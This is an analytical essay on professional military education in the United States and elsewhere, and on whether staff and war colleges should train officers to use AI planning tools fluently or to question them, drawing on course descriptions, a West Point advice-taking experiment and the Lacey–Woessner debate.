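# Should military staff and war colleges teach officers to use AI fluently or to doubt it?

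## Staff colleges, war colleges and AI planning tools

Professional military education (PME) is the schooling officers receive at intervals through their careers. Majors and their equivalents go to staff colleges, and some of those who rise further go on to war colleges. Both teach officers to plan military operations, which is largely a matter of reading, arguing and writing. Large language models, AI systems trained on text that answer requests in ordinary language, can now draft much of that writing. Faculties disagree about whether to produce graduates who use AI in everything they do or graduates who can first reason without it and will challenge what it recommends. Most of the public evidence on the question comes from the United States, much of it from small classroom trials.

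### The levels of officer schooling

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the American armed services, divide officer schooling into five levels in their *Officer Professional Military Education Policy* (2024). Pre-commissioning schools prepare people to become officers. Lieutenants and captains then take primary courses in the tactics and skills of their own service. Majors attend staff colleges, the intermediate level, and lieutenant colonels and colonels attend war colleges, the senior level. Generals and admirals have their own courses. The levels are set by rank, not age, but as a rough guide officers reach staff college in their thirties and war college in their forties.

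Resident courses at staff and war colleges usually last ten months, as they do at the Army Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, and at the Army War College. The Army War College teaches about 384 resident students a year and enrols about 482 more each summer in a two-year course that combines distance study with time on campus. Classes are small, which partly explains why classroom trials of AI involve so few people. The Joint Chiefs require one faculty member for every four students at staff colleges and one for every 3.5 at war colleges, and the whole student body of the Marine Corps War College fits into two seminars.

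Staff colleges train officers to plan operations and campaigns in a large headquarters, and war colleges train strategists and advisers to the most senior commanders. The Joint Chiefs ask for critical thinking at both levels, and in the first of their six required areas of learning they expect officers to "distinguish reliable from unreliable information to form reasoned decisions". They also want assessments to resemble, as far as possible, the conditions in which graduates will later work. These two requirements were easy to meet together until headquarters began to use AI. A realistic planning exercise may now include an AI tool, which may do part of the reasoning that the exercise was meant to develop.

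The American services have long believed that hard study makes good commanders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Educating for Joint Warfighting* (2024) points out that thirty-three of the thirty-four Army officers who rose to corps command in the Second World War had taught in the military schools between the wars. The figure is less telling than it looks because it isn't compared with the number of instructors who never rose that far. But it helps explain why the chiefs want future leaders to spend thousands of hours in deliberate practice, and why some faculty worry about which of those hours AI might take over.

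### How a staff plans, and where AI can enter

The staff of a joint headquarters, which commands forces from several services, follows a set sequence called the joint planning process. The Army's version, the military decision-making process, is similar. Suppose a task force receives an order to reopen a port that enemy troops have closed.

The staff begins with mission analysis. Officers read the order, list the tasks it states and the tasks it implies (clearing mines from the harbour, for instance), separate facts from assumptions, study the enemy and restate the mission in their own words. An AI planner, meaning an AI tool that helps a staff analyse a mission or proposes plans, can summarise the order, extract the tasks and draft the assessment of the enemy. *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by the Fort Leavenworth instructors Edward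 Olson and John Yanikov, describes tools of this sort that their students built. One tool mapped an adversary's centre of gravity, the source of its power to fight, and traced which capabilities depended on which, so that the students could look for weak points to attack. A mistake at this stage is serious because every later step builds on the analysis.

Next the staff develops courses of action, the candidate plans from which the commander will choose. For the port, these might be a landing from the sea, an advance by road, or a siege that cuts off the defenders' supplies. They have to differ in substance for the later comparison to be useful. An AI planner can propose a list within minutes, or work out the details of an idea that an officer has sketched. In *Change or Just Cheating?*, Devine and Graham (2026) describe a prototype of the second kind from an Army classroom where Devine teaches.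 Students used an AI agent to explore ideas and test assumptions while they developed a course of action. The agent later gave them feedback, based on a marking scheme, on how well they had used it.

In the next step, wargaming, the staff plays through each course of action in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, with an officer playing the enemy. An AI planner can suggest enemy moves, keep the record or estimate losses and fuel use. The Leavenworth students built a tool for this step too. If one model both writes the plan and plays the enemy, possibilities missing from the plan may well be missing from the enemy's moves too.

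After wargaming, the staff compares the courses of action, often by scoring each one on criteria such as risk, speed and expected casualties. Software can easily fill in the scores. It is harder to decide how much each criterion should count, which is a judgment about what the commander is prepared to lose. A staff that accepts a tool's default weights leaves that judgment to the tool.

Finally, the commander accepts one course of action, combines several, or sends the staff back to work. An AI planner may recommend a course of action before this decision and draft the written order after it. Olson and Yanikov mostly emphasize speed, and expect AI to give officers more time for analysis. Their account is good evidence of what students can build, but it does little to show that the resulting plans were better, because they report no comparison with student staffs that planned without AI.

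### What a language model does, and three ways it can mislead

Most of these tools rely on a large language model, which predicts text piece by piece. Software first splits the user's request into short pieces. The model then uses patterns from its training text to calculate how likely each possible next piece is, adds one of the likelier ones, and repeats the calculation on the lengthened text until the answer is complete. No step in this procedure looks up a fact. Developers can add such a step with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a library for relevant passages, such as sections of a doctrine manual, and gives them to the model along with the request. This tends to make answers more accurate, but the model still composes the answer and can misread a passage or guess when information is missing.

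A wrong guess that reads like knowledge is called a hallucination. The glossary to Marine Corps University's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines it as false, nonsensical or invented information that a model presents with high confidence and in fluent language. An AI planner working on the port might report that the main pier can bear a 70-ton tank when no document in its library gives a load limit, and that figure would look exactly like the reliable ones around it.

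Unlike hallucination, which is a fault in the machine's output, automation bias is a fault in how people respond to that output. It is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss problems that the system fails to flag. For example, a logistics officer might send a fuel convoy down the coast road because the planner marks it as open, even though a drone photograph on the next screen shows that a bridge on it has collapsed.

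Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. If an AI planning tool first estimates that the enemy reserve will take twelve hours to reach the port, and new reports then place that reserve much closer, the staff may revise the figure to ten hours when a fresh calculation would have produced four. This can happen even to officers who do not trust the tool at all, and a colonel's offhand guess can have the same effect. Requiring officers to write down their own estimate before they see the tool's may therefore reduce anchoring more than teaching them that AI is unreliable.

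### The Action Plan and the "Senior Military Colleges"

Official pressure on the armed forces to adopt AI has grown quickly since the summer of 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the Trump White House published that July, described AI as a race for global dominance. It recommended that the Pentagon grow its Senior Military Colleges "into hubs of AI research, development, and talent building" (DefenseScoop, 2025). These hubs were to foster courses specifically on AI, including its use and development (Defense One, 2025).

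Several writers have taken this passage to mean the war colleges. Breaking Defense reported that the plan tasked the department with making "its war colleges" hubs of AI research. Jensen (2025), in *Building a New Brain*, read it as a call to remake senior officer education and used it to support his proposal to turn military schools into laboratories for AI-assisted planning.

In American law, the "senior military colleges" are schools where students train as cadets, many of them alongside an ordinary degree. Section 2111a of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* lists six: Texas A&M University, Norwich University, the Virginia Military Institute, The Citadel, Virginia Polytechnic Institute and State University, and the University of North Georgia. The section covers commandants of cadets, the Reserve Officers' Training Corps and the right of qualified graduates to serve on active duty.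 Serving colonels do not attend these schools. The term is easily confused with "senior service colleges", the usual collective name for the war colleges.

The Action Plan capitalises the phrase as a name, and the aim that DefenseScoop quotes, teaching AI skills "to future generations", suits twenty-year-old cadets better than officers in their forties. The passage therefore probably has no bearing on staff or war colleges, though the drafters may have used the phrase loosely. Either way, it is a recommendation, not an order, so it lends little authority to Jensen's proposal, which can still be judged on its own merits.

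### Rules and orders that do reach the colleges

The stronger pressure comes from the Pentagon. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and to bring AI more fully into military planning. One of his seven lead projects, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at every level of classification. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of public release, and told officials to measure how much people use AI and use the results to guide funding. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

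The memorandum does not mention staff or war colleges, but it could still affect them, because exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities" will face a funding review. The Secretary did not specify whether a classroom planning exercise counts. The schools have come under other pressure too. Devine and Graham mention a comprehensive review of all military education and training based on White House AI policy. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from an advocacy group, Rocco writes that a 2026 White House national security memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and expand their technical talent.

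The Joint Chiefs have moved more slowly. Their education policy dates from April 2024, and they still listed it as current in April 2026. It requires schools to teach "disruptive technology", but AI does not appear in the five outcomes it requires of graduates or in its six areas of learning. The chairman can act faster by naming special areas of emphasis, which every joint programme must then address for three academic years. He can do this without rewriting the policy or any school's stated learning outcomes.

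That leaves much of the detail to the services and their schools, and practice varies. Devine and Graham complain that swings between bans and conditional permission have left people confused. The Marine Corps has gone furthest towards a general rule. In May 2026 it ordered basic AI training for its whole force (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026), and on 1 June the president of Marine Corps University signed the policy whose glossary defines hallucination. That policy replaced one from October 2023 and approvingly quotes the Secretary's sentence about imperfect alignment.

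Marine Corps University's new policy lets students use generative AI in any setting unless a faculty member or director restricts it. Restrictions on ordinary assignments are meant to be exceptional, and a teacher who wants one must explain in the syllabus or the assignment which intellectual or warfighting skill it serves. The policy allows restrictions either to develop students' unaided abilities or to establish a baseline of individual proficiency, and it links both purposes to the possibility that AI will be unavailable or compromised in combat.

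Yet the same document forbids students to let AI replace their own foundational analysis or critical thought, and it also lets faculty ban AI from examinations and other graded work that measures individual knowledge. That could describe much of what any college grades, so a determined teacher has more room to ban AI than the word "exceptional" suggests. How much teachers use that room will depend on the directors of the individual schools. GenAI.mil is also more limited in the classroom than in the Secretary's plan, because students may enter controlled unclassified information but nothing classified, and many real war plans are classified.

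The Pentagon still asks for officers who can think for themselves. The Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) cancelled some fellowships that officers could take in place of a war college year. In it, the Secretary said he wanted to return these schools to their original purpose of preparing "critical thinkers" who can plan joint operations. He issued it within weeks of the AI strategy. A war college has ten months to satisfy both, and only the AI strategy came with orders to count how often people use the tools.

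## What AI fluency means in current courses

AI fluency, in its basic sense, is the ability to get useful work from AI tools. Military schools use the phrase loosely, along with "AI literacy" and "AI proficiency". It can refer to operating a tool, understanding how it works, building new tools with it, or knowing where it fails. An officer can have some of these abilities without the others, so two colleges can both promise fluent graduates and mean different things.

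### Four abilities under one name

Operating a tool means getting a usable answer out of it. An officer on the staff that has to reopen the port would attach the order, ask the AI planner for the implied tasks, narrow the request if the first list is too general, and turn the result into a briefing. People learn this quickly, and an instructor can easily tell whether they have learned it.

Understanding how a tool works means being able to explain why it gave the answer it did. Leavitt (2024), in slides on the Army University's website, breaks this down into competencies such as describing how computers represent knowledge and make decisions, and which steps machine learning involves. An officer who can say in class that a language model only predicts likely text may still forget it when working late at night to finish a plan.

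In these courses, building usually means making an AI agent, which is a language model given instructions and reference documents for one job. The builder has to decide what the job is, which documents matter and what a good answer looks like, and this takes real analysis. Builders probably also learn something about failure when early versions give silly answers. But making an agent could also make them less critical of it, since people tend to be fond of things they have made.

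An officer may know in general that language models are poor sources of exact figures that their documents don't contain, and still not notice that a pier's load limit is such a figure. Noticing often takes knowledge that no AI course supplies. An engineer officer will doubt that an old pier can carry a 70-ton tank because she knows about piers. Error-catching is therefore harder to teach in a module on AI, because much of the skill comes from the rest of the curriculum.

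In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia borrow the term "mis-skilling" from a medical paper, where it means that AI use reinforces incorrect practice. They widen it to cover people who become good at prompting without understanding what the output means. They list it with never-skilling, when early reliance on AI keeps people from acquiring a skill at all, and deskilling, when a skill they already have fades from disuse, as with old-fashioned navigation. Of the three, mis-skilling bears most directly on course design, because a course that teaches only prompting may produce officers who feel competent but cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

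### The Army's courses at Fort Leavenworth

The fullest accounts come from Fort Leavenworth. *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education* (Yandura, 2025) describes a module at the School of Advanced Military Studies, where selected officers spend a further year on operational planning after staff college. In late July 2025 the school ran three lessons over three days, totalling ten and a half classroom hours. Topics included AI theory, ethics, applying AI tools and leading organisations that use them. Students worked with tools such as CamoGPT and Ask Sage "for several hours", according to Major Justin Webb, one of the module's developers. Theory, ethics and leadership shared the remaining time, so the module was probably mainly an introduction to operating the tools.

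Unusually, six students from the outgoing class drafted the module with two faculty mentors, and the faculty adopted their draft almost unchanged for the incoming class. Students know what their peers find confusing, and Yandura quotes a faculty member who valued their help in setting the objectives. But officers who have only recently learned to use these tools are less likely to know how the tools go wrong. An armour officer who took the module said that after the second day he could use AI tools he "had never even heard of". Officers can easily learn to use new tools in the module's ten and a half hours, but that is little time to learn when to distrust them.

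The Command and General Staff College's AI Basics elective is more than four times as long, at 48 hours. DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* (2026), an article from the American military's public affairs service, reports that 130 students completed the course in 2026. Nearly two thirds had little or no experience using AI in an operational environment. The students came from most branches of the American forces and from allied and partner countries, and included chaplains, medical officers and military police as well as intelligence and signals officers.

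The instructors, Lieutenant Colonels Timothy Williams and Anthony Joyce, opened the course by asking how many students knew how their rifle works. Williams calls AI "just another weapon system". Students learn how developers build and train a model, what tokens are (the short pieces that software splits text into) and how a model takes in data, much as recruits learn how gas drives the bolt of an M4 rifle. They then use that knowledge to build agents for problems in the units they are about to join. The course covers operating, understanding and building, though DVIDS does not say how many of the 48 hours go to each.

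The rifle analogy is a good argument for teaching how a model works, because a soldier who understands the mechanism can clear a stoppage. It is less useful for explaining failure, because a jammed rifle stops firing, whereas a language model that has gone wrong keeps producing fluent text. A misaligned sight would be a better comparison. The rifle fires normally but misses, and the soldier finds out only by shooting at a target in a known position, which is why soldiers zero their rifles before relying on them. The equivalent for an AI planner would be to try it on problems whose answers the instructor already knows. The published description of the elective doesn't mention anything like this.

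Students in the course built their own AI agents. Lieutenant Colonel Victor Simukonda of the Zambian army built Vanguard, which helps soldiers understand doctrine and military information. Major Andrew Fletcher, a civil affairs officer, built one to help analyse the growing amount of data that small detachments collect. Fletcher also said the course had changed how he thinks: when he receives data, he now considers how AI could use it. The instructors would presumably count that as success, but it could also be an early sign of mis-skilling, and one remark isn't enough to tell which. An officer who sorts information by what a machine can process may neglect the rest, such as how a mayor behaved when soldiers asked about the harbour.

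Joyce expects the number of students who leave with AI proficiency to nearly triple in the next academic year. Williams says some of the elective's opening lessons will move into the first part of the common curriculum, which every student takes.

That wider course already includes AI. Olson and Yanikov of Small Wars Journal insist that students need a sound grasp of doctrine and the planning process before AI can usefully speed up that process. Even so, instructors introduce commercial and military tools early in the academic year. Students first discuss possible uses, then apply simple AI skills to particular planning steps, and later design their own retrieval systems and planning tools. Olson and Yanikov also say that graduates must understand these tools well enough to spot hallucination and "drift", by which they seem to mean output that wanders from its purpose. To illustrate the need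 for review, they print a hand-drawn diagram beside the versions that ChatGPT and Gemini made of it. Their account is the clearest statement from Leavenworth that fluency includes knowing where a tool fails, but they do not say how many hours are spent teaching this.

The teaching hours are known for one small example. Before a one-day AI wargame for 32 students, which the college publicised in January 2026, students and faculty received two hours of basic instruction. According to DVIDS's *More than a buzzword*, it covered an overview, prompt construction and "human override of outputs". If the time was split evenly, override got about forty minutes. Captain Regina Ebell, who helped build the wargame's agent, said her most valuable lesson was not to accept the first answer but to refine it through increasingly precise prompts. That is good practice, but it is mostly a lesson in operating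 the tool, because better prompts make an answer fit the question more closely without establishing that it is true.

### The war colleges and Marine Corps University

The published account of AI fluency at the Army War College concerns teachers more than students. *Embracing the Inevitable* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by the instructors Kelly Ihme and Matt Rasmussen, argues that faculty must become competent with AI before they can teach officers about it. Ihme and Rasmussen use it to summarise readings, draft lessons and quizzes, help with grading and soften the wording of critical comments. They had Gemini write the article's abstract and printed the prompt above it. They think regular practice matters more than the choice of tool, which amounts to treating fluency as skill in operating AI. Devine and Graham also want faculty to use AI but are warier about feedback. They call it hypocritical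 for a teacher to pass off an algorithm's comments as authentic, and want teachers to keep the final say on grades.

Ihme and Rasmussen also describe an exercise in which an instructor gives students an answer from ChatGPT or Gemini and asks them to find its biases and inaccuracies. Any seminar could do this at almost no cost. Its weakness is that students are told to look for faults, which officers on a working staff would not be. Including some sound answers would make the exercise harder and closer to the job.

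DVIDS's *U.S. Naval War College students and faculty discuss uses* (2026) describes two days of AI events at the college, on 30 and 31 July 2026. On the first day, incoming students attended workshops on topics including cybersecurity and law as they relate to AI, with speakers from the Pentagon's AI office and the Navy's legal branch. The second day was for faculty. Amanda Rosen, who teaches at the college's Teaching Excellence Center, had planned a small gathering to share good practice, but fifteen colleagues offered to present and 265 people registered, some from other American military schools. They discussed course design, preparing for class discussions, security and wargaming.

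Rosen said that new users mostly want AI to do menial tasks, but that it also lets teachers do things they couldn't do before. The college's president, Rear Admiral Darryl Walker, went further, saying that AI can provide "crystal clear battlespace awareness". Students who took him literally would see little reason to check AI's output. A day of talks can introduce new students to AI, but the published topics don't show whether anyone taught them to use a tool or to question one.

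*The Next School of War* (Tracy and Jensen, 2026) traces Marine Corps University's work with AI back further, to 2018, when Project Athena used wargame tournaments to gather data on human decisions that could help machines generate courses of action. By the 2024 academic year, students were building their own tools. *The classroom is a battle lab* (Jensen, 2024) describes how students at the Expeditionary Warfare School, a course for captains, helped build models on tactics. At the School of Advanced Warfighting, which like its Army counterpart takes officers beyond the staff-college course, faculty and students built AI "co-pilots" that drew on military history, theory and doctrine. The models also helped a Pentagon task force work out how to test generative AI, which brought students close to a systematic study of where models fail. Yet Jensen says even failed experiments were worthwhile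 because officers learned about the bureaucratic and cultural obstacles to new technology. In explaining this, he doesn't mention what they learned about the models' mistakes.

In August 2026, Jensen and the university's president, Brigadier General Matthew Tracy, set out reforms meant mainly to give students more time in secure rooms, studying the technical side of modern war with classified material. A graduate of the staff college should be able to direct one joint task force in combat, and a graduate of the war college should be able to coordinate several. Historians on the faculty now attend "space camp" to learn orbital mechanics. The next round of changes includes AI, wargaming and "battle labs", in which students work on real problems for operational commands.

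So far the university has let each school experiment with AI in its own way. Tracy and Jensen say that this will continue, but that joint operations also call for more deliberate teaching, with room for "critique and reflection". The university will create classrooms where students learn how models work and "what problems they can and cannot solve". No other American school described here commits so explicitly to teaching the limits of AI. This is still a plan, with no set hours or syllabus. It may also be hard to carry out, because the new curriculum is moving into rooms where much of the material is classified, and students are not allowed to enter classified material into GenAI.mil. Unless the university finds tools cleared for those rooms, students will have to study AI separately from modern war plans.

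### Starting with almost no AI

Brigadier General James Valpiani, the new dean of the Air Force Academy, wants cadets to start with almost no AI and show what they can do in supervised or oral tests. Later they would use it as a tutor, critic, simulator and collaborator, and at the highest level it could form part of their final-year projects. Colorado Politics' *Air Force Academy cadets will need to learn to think for themselves* reports that he presented this plan to the academy's Board of Visitors, its outside advisers, in July 2026. He proposed it because some cadets arrive with gaps in their preparation that he links to overuse or misuse of AI at school, while others never used it there.

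Cadets are undergraduates, and the plan doesn't transfer automatically to majors who have been writing orders for a decade. In Augier and Porchia's terms, never-skilling looks like the greater danger for a cadet and deskilling for a colonel. But rank is a poor guide to who is a beginner. A major may arrive at staff college as an expert on artillery who has never planned a campaign for a joint task force. The college is there to teach that skill, and in learning it he is much like the cadet. Olson and Yanikov insist on fundamentals before acceleration for similar reasons, although at Leavenworth the whole sequence has to fit into ten months.

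Valpiani's plan also needs enough faculty to give oral tests, which take a lot of time. An academy survey found that the number of people working under the dean had fallen by more than 100, though that count is imprecise and includes contractors and support staff. Colorado Politics reports that the Secretary of the Air Force has agreed to restore 26 civilian faculty posts. The tiered approach is still a vision, and the academy has no results from it.

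Australian and Portuguese material shows a similar concern with independent thought. A Royal Australian Air Force learning page warns that AI may erode independent reasoning. It asks readers to recognise the risks of dependence, understand what AI can and cannot do for military education, and balance AI-assisted learning with their own thinking. Martins (2026), in *Integration Of Generative Artificial Intelligence In Military Training*, gave first-year cadets at the Portuguese Military Academy a questionnaire about generative AI, and framed the problem as a balance between the technology's potential and the cadets' ability to analyse for themselves. Foreign students also take American teaching home. Simukonda saw the Leavenworth elective as a chance to narrow the capability gap between partner armies, and a British intelligence officer who took the 2025 module afterwards called AI "an imperative".

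### Which abilities get the teaching time

None of these accounts breaks down teaching hours by the four abilities, so only total teaching time can be compared. "Not mentioned" in the table means that the published description omits the point, though an instructor may well have covered it in class.

| Course or programme | Teaching time | Operating | Understanding | Building | Knowing where it fails |
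|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School of Advanced Military Studies, module, 2025 | 10.5 hours | Yes, "several hours" | Yes, as AI theory | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Command and General Staff College, AI Basics, 2026 | 48 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through the rifle analogy |
| Command and General Staff College, wargame preparation | 2 hours | Yes | Overview | By a few students beforehand | Overriding outputs |
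| Command and General Staff College, main course | Not given | Yes | Yes | Yes | A stated requirement |
| Army War College, faculty practice, 2025 | Not given | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Critiques of AI answers |
| Naval War College, student workshops, 2026 | One day | Unclear | Unclear | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Marine Corps University | Not given | Varies by school | Planned | In pilots | Planned |
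| Air Force Academy, tiered plan | Not given | After a period with almost none | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Nearly every programme teaches officers to operate AI. Where programmes cover its failures, the coverage is less definite: perhaps forty minutes before a wargame, a seminar exercise, a requirement and a promise. Devine and Graham complained in January 2026 that AI reforms were still peripheral, and gave the example of an instructor who suddenly introduces a new AI agent in the middle of a planning exercise. The 48-hour elective is a more serious effort, but it is optional and its second pillar is building.

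### What the courses measure

The colleges mostly report enrollment, what students built and how students felt about the courses. The Naval War College counted registrations, students in the elective built agents, and students from the 2025 module at Leavenworth said they had changed their minds about AI. The agents are the most substantial of these results, because they show that students can build a working tool. But they don't show that the tool gives correct answers or that the students would notice wrong ones.

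Tracy and Jensen, franker than most, write that it is "too early to say" whether their reforms have worked, and that the real test will be what commanders think of the graduates. Their early evidence is encouraging but informal. Students could explain better than earlier classes how particular effects serve the aims of a campaign. They also piloted an assessment of how well students write a commander's estimate under time pressure and uncertainty. The early evidence and the assessment both concern joint warfare in general, so neither would show what students had learned about AI.

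Some of the figures in circulation do not measure AI fluency. *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College*, a Military.com article about pilot projects in planning and wargaming, includes a claim that AI halved course failures and saved more than two million dollars in a year. The claim comes from the chief executive of a company that sells AI training tools, and refers to an unnamed partner in the Department of the Navy. The article quotes nobody from the war college. A toolkit from the PfP Consortium, a network of defence academies, collects structured feedback from instructors and trainees to help schools decide which AI tools to keep, but it does not assess the students.

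None of the published accounts of these courses describes a test of whether students caught a tool's mistakes. The closest is an experiment at West Point, which educates cadets rather than staff officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran it in May 2025 with 236 volunteers from a required course on international relations (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Each cadet saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether they were friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, some of it wrong, that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer.

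The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. After receiving advice, cadets changed their answer 14 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the other group. Defense One reports that cadets were less than half as likely to trust mistaken advice from the machine. It credits West Point's teaching, including an academic theme on humans and machines in 2024–25, and says such efforts "seemed to work".

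The data do not fully support that conclusion. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, where guessing would get about half right. People who can recognise the aircraft have less reason to follow bad advice than people who are close to guessing. The cadets may simply have known the subject better, as the engineer officer knows about piers. Kahn and colleagues controlled for individual differences and think training helps, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had made AI errors familiar to almost everyone.

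Defense One also reports that cadets paid more attention than most users to signs of the tool's confidence. In the experiment, those signs were statements that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training. The researchers varied these statements independently of whether the advice was right, so the statements could not help anyone catch any specific error. Checking a system's test record is a sensible habit, and useful when the record is honest, but noticing that a particular answer is wrong is a different skill.

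A staff college could adapt the design to its own work. The AI Basics elective had 130 students, most of them near beginners, and 48 hours of teaching. Its instructors could give students one AI-written mission analysis at the start and a comparable one at the end, each with a few errors planted among sound passages. Counting both the errors students found and the sound passages they rejected would show whether the course had made them better at judging AI output or only more suspicious of it.

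## The dispute over unrestricted use and mastery without AI

James Lacey and Matthew Woessner, two civilian professors, have been arguing in print about AI in military classrooms since 2025. Lacey holds a chair of war studies at Marine Corps University and teaches at its war college. Woessner is a dean at National Defense University and used to teach at the Army War College. Both are enthusiastic about the technology. Lacey wants officers to use AI in all their coursework. Woessner wants them to use it too, but also to show regularly that they can manage without it.

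### The exchange, April 2025 to January 2026

Lacey opened the dispute in April with *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom* (2025). He had let students use AI "unfettered" that academic year in the classes he controlled. He argued that schools could not enforce restrictions, that AI would do most of his graduates' professional writing, and that it would strengthen their critical thinking. He also argued that professors who used AI would replace those who refused. A note under the article discloses that ChatGPT drafted parts of it, especially the conclusion, which describes resistance to AI as "strategically negligent".

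Six months later, Woessner (2025), in *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, agreed that trying to keep students away from AI was unrealistic, but objected that Lacey had left schools only two options, permissiveness or draconian restriction. He proposed a middle way, in which students do some assignments with AI and also pass AI-free checkpoints, which are assessments during a course that they complete without it. He compared this to learning arithmetic before using a calculator. When he taught statistics, he made students work out regressions by hand before using software.

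Lacey replied in November with a much harsher article, *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He wrote that the remaining skeptics had "opted for obsolescence". He now thought AI threatened the jobs of all but a few civilian professors, including some who were comfortable with it. He also accepted the binary choice that Woessner had accused him of posing, arguing that professors must integrate AI into everything they and their students do or face "academic oblivion".

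Lacey also changed Woessner's position slightly. According to Lacey, Woessner wants schools to "first" teach students to live without AI, but Woessner had written that they "must also" do so. Woessner's wording allows work with and without AI in the same week, while Lacey's could keep AI out of a ten-month course for much of the year. Woessner contributed to the misreading with his calculator example, in which arithmetic does come first. But his practical proposals mix the two kinds of work, with checkpoints spread through the year and AI assignments in between.

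Woessner (2026) had replied by mid-January 2026 in *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*. He said he aimed to point out students' vulnerabilities and suggest how a curriculum could manage them, without prescribing what individual courses should do. He focused on Lacey's claims that PME is not "grade school" and that every student in it already knows AI makes things up. RealClearEducation's *The Limits of A.I. in Military Education* (2026), published that month, also rejects a choice between banning AI and letting it replace students' reading, writing, research and reasoning. Devine and Graham quote Woessner as saying that "only humans" can teach students to evaluate strategic problems independently. That is a stronger claim than he made in October, and he would need evidence for it.

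### How Lacey teaches

Lacey's classes are more demanding than the phrase "unrestricted use" suggests. He has permanently dropped writing assessments. Students still write, using AI heavily, but they hand in a list of their prompts so that he can follow their thinking. For most classes, he planned to split his seminars of 15 or 16 students into groups of seven or eight, which would leave "no place for students to hide". He covers fewer topics and assigns more whole books.

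Each topic has its own folder. The one on the Napoleonic era contains the readings, AI-generated study guides and podcasts based on them, and a custom chatbot loaded with published works that Lacey chose. Students teach themselves from this material before class. In class, he plans to speak for ten or fifteen minutes and leave most of the discussion to them. For wargames, he built a chatbot that plays Xi Jinping, based on the Chinese leader's speeches and biography.

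In the autumn of 2025 Lacey gave a new class about four hours of instruction in the main AI tools and later asked the students how they were using them. One had built a chain of agents that follows the news, recommends changes to American strategy documents, and passes them to simulated versions of the president and two cabinet secretaries for comment. Others had AI attack their understanding of a seminar after it ended, or check Lacey's causal claims while he was still teaching. He finds the checking annoying but says it makes him prepare better.

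The small groups probably matter more to this method than the prompt lists. A list shows what a student asked but not which answers the student rejected, or why, and a chatbot can write prompts too. A teacher who questions seven officers for an hour will learn more. This takes a lot of teaching time, which Lacey frees up by using AI to cut his preparation from days to about an hour per class. That much questioning is harder to reconcile with his November plan for more students and fewer teachers.

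He is also willing to use AI for grading. He described his standards to an AI tool in a few sentences and gave it 30 old papers, and it gave each one the same grade he had. He doesn't report how the grades were spread, and a perfect match would be less impressive if most of the papers had earned the same grade. Small Wars Journal's *AI-First Professional Military Education* (2026) argues that schools should try out AI agents on grading, where mistakes do little harm, before the forces rely on them in the "kill chain". That order makes sense, although an agent that grades essays well may still be bad at choosing targets.

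### The premises behind unrestricted use

Lacey is right that schools cannot police AI use in work that students do at home. He cites a figure that 88 percent of college students use AI several times a week and estimates, from asking dozens of his own students, that well over half of them use it. Devine and Graham also tell schools to assume that students will use it wherever nobody is watching. But schools can control AI use in a supervised room, which is all that Woessner's checkpoints require.

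Lacey describes a student who, before an oral examination, had AI tools analyse Lacey's online writings and predict his questions. All four questions Lacey asked were on the list, but he does not say how long the list was, and the student still had to answer aloud. The story mainly shows that Lacey's questions were predictable, though it might seem to count against supervised tests too. In any case, a school's inability to prevent something at home, whether using AI or skimming the readings, is a poor reason to recommend it.

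Lacey's next premise is that war college students, who are close to forty or past it, can already read, write and reason. He adds that current programmes do almost nothing to improve their reading and writing. If so, schools would lose little by handing some of that work to AI. Yet he mentions a colleague who spent up to 20 hours a week teaching students to write. Lacey considers those hours wasted because writing centres exist and AI will take over most professional writing. This is a different argument from his premise that officers already write well, because it assumes they will not need to. The most senior American officers have said that all graduates should have "effective written, verbal, and visual communications skills", in a statement quoted by Ryan, a retired Australian general, in his newsletter *Futura Doctrina*.

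Students' lack of subject knowledge is a bigger problem for this premise, and Lacey describes it well. In April he explained that Socratic teaching almost never works in military schools because students usually know little more about a topic than what they read the night before. Officers who know that little are poorly equipped to notice a chatbot's mistakes about Napoleon, however old they are. Lacey accepts that critical thinking requires a large body of knowledge to test assumptions against, but he believes AI will help students build it faster. That claim about tutoring is a better answer to Woessner than the argument from students' age.

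Lacey also thinks that every officer student probably knows AI often invents things. "Thus, no one is 'surrendering' their judgment," he concludes in Small Wars Journal. This does not follow, because an officer who knows this in general can still miss a particular error, such as an invented load limit for a pier. The temptation to rely on AI is evidently familiar, since one of Lacey's own students warns against using it as "the easy button". Devine and Graham describe officers handing in AI-written papers with bizarre reasoning and wrong citations. Lacey could reply that such officers would soon be found out in a group of seven, or that people take less care over coursework than over a real operation. Both replies are plausible, but he has no evidence for either.

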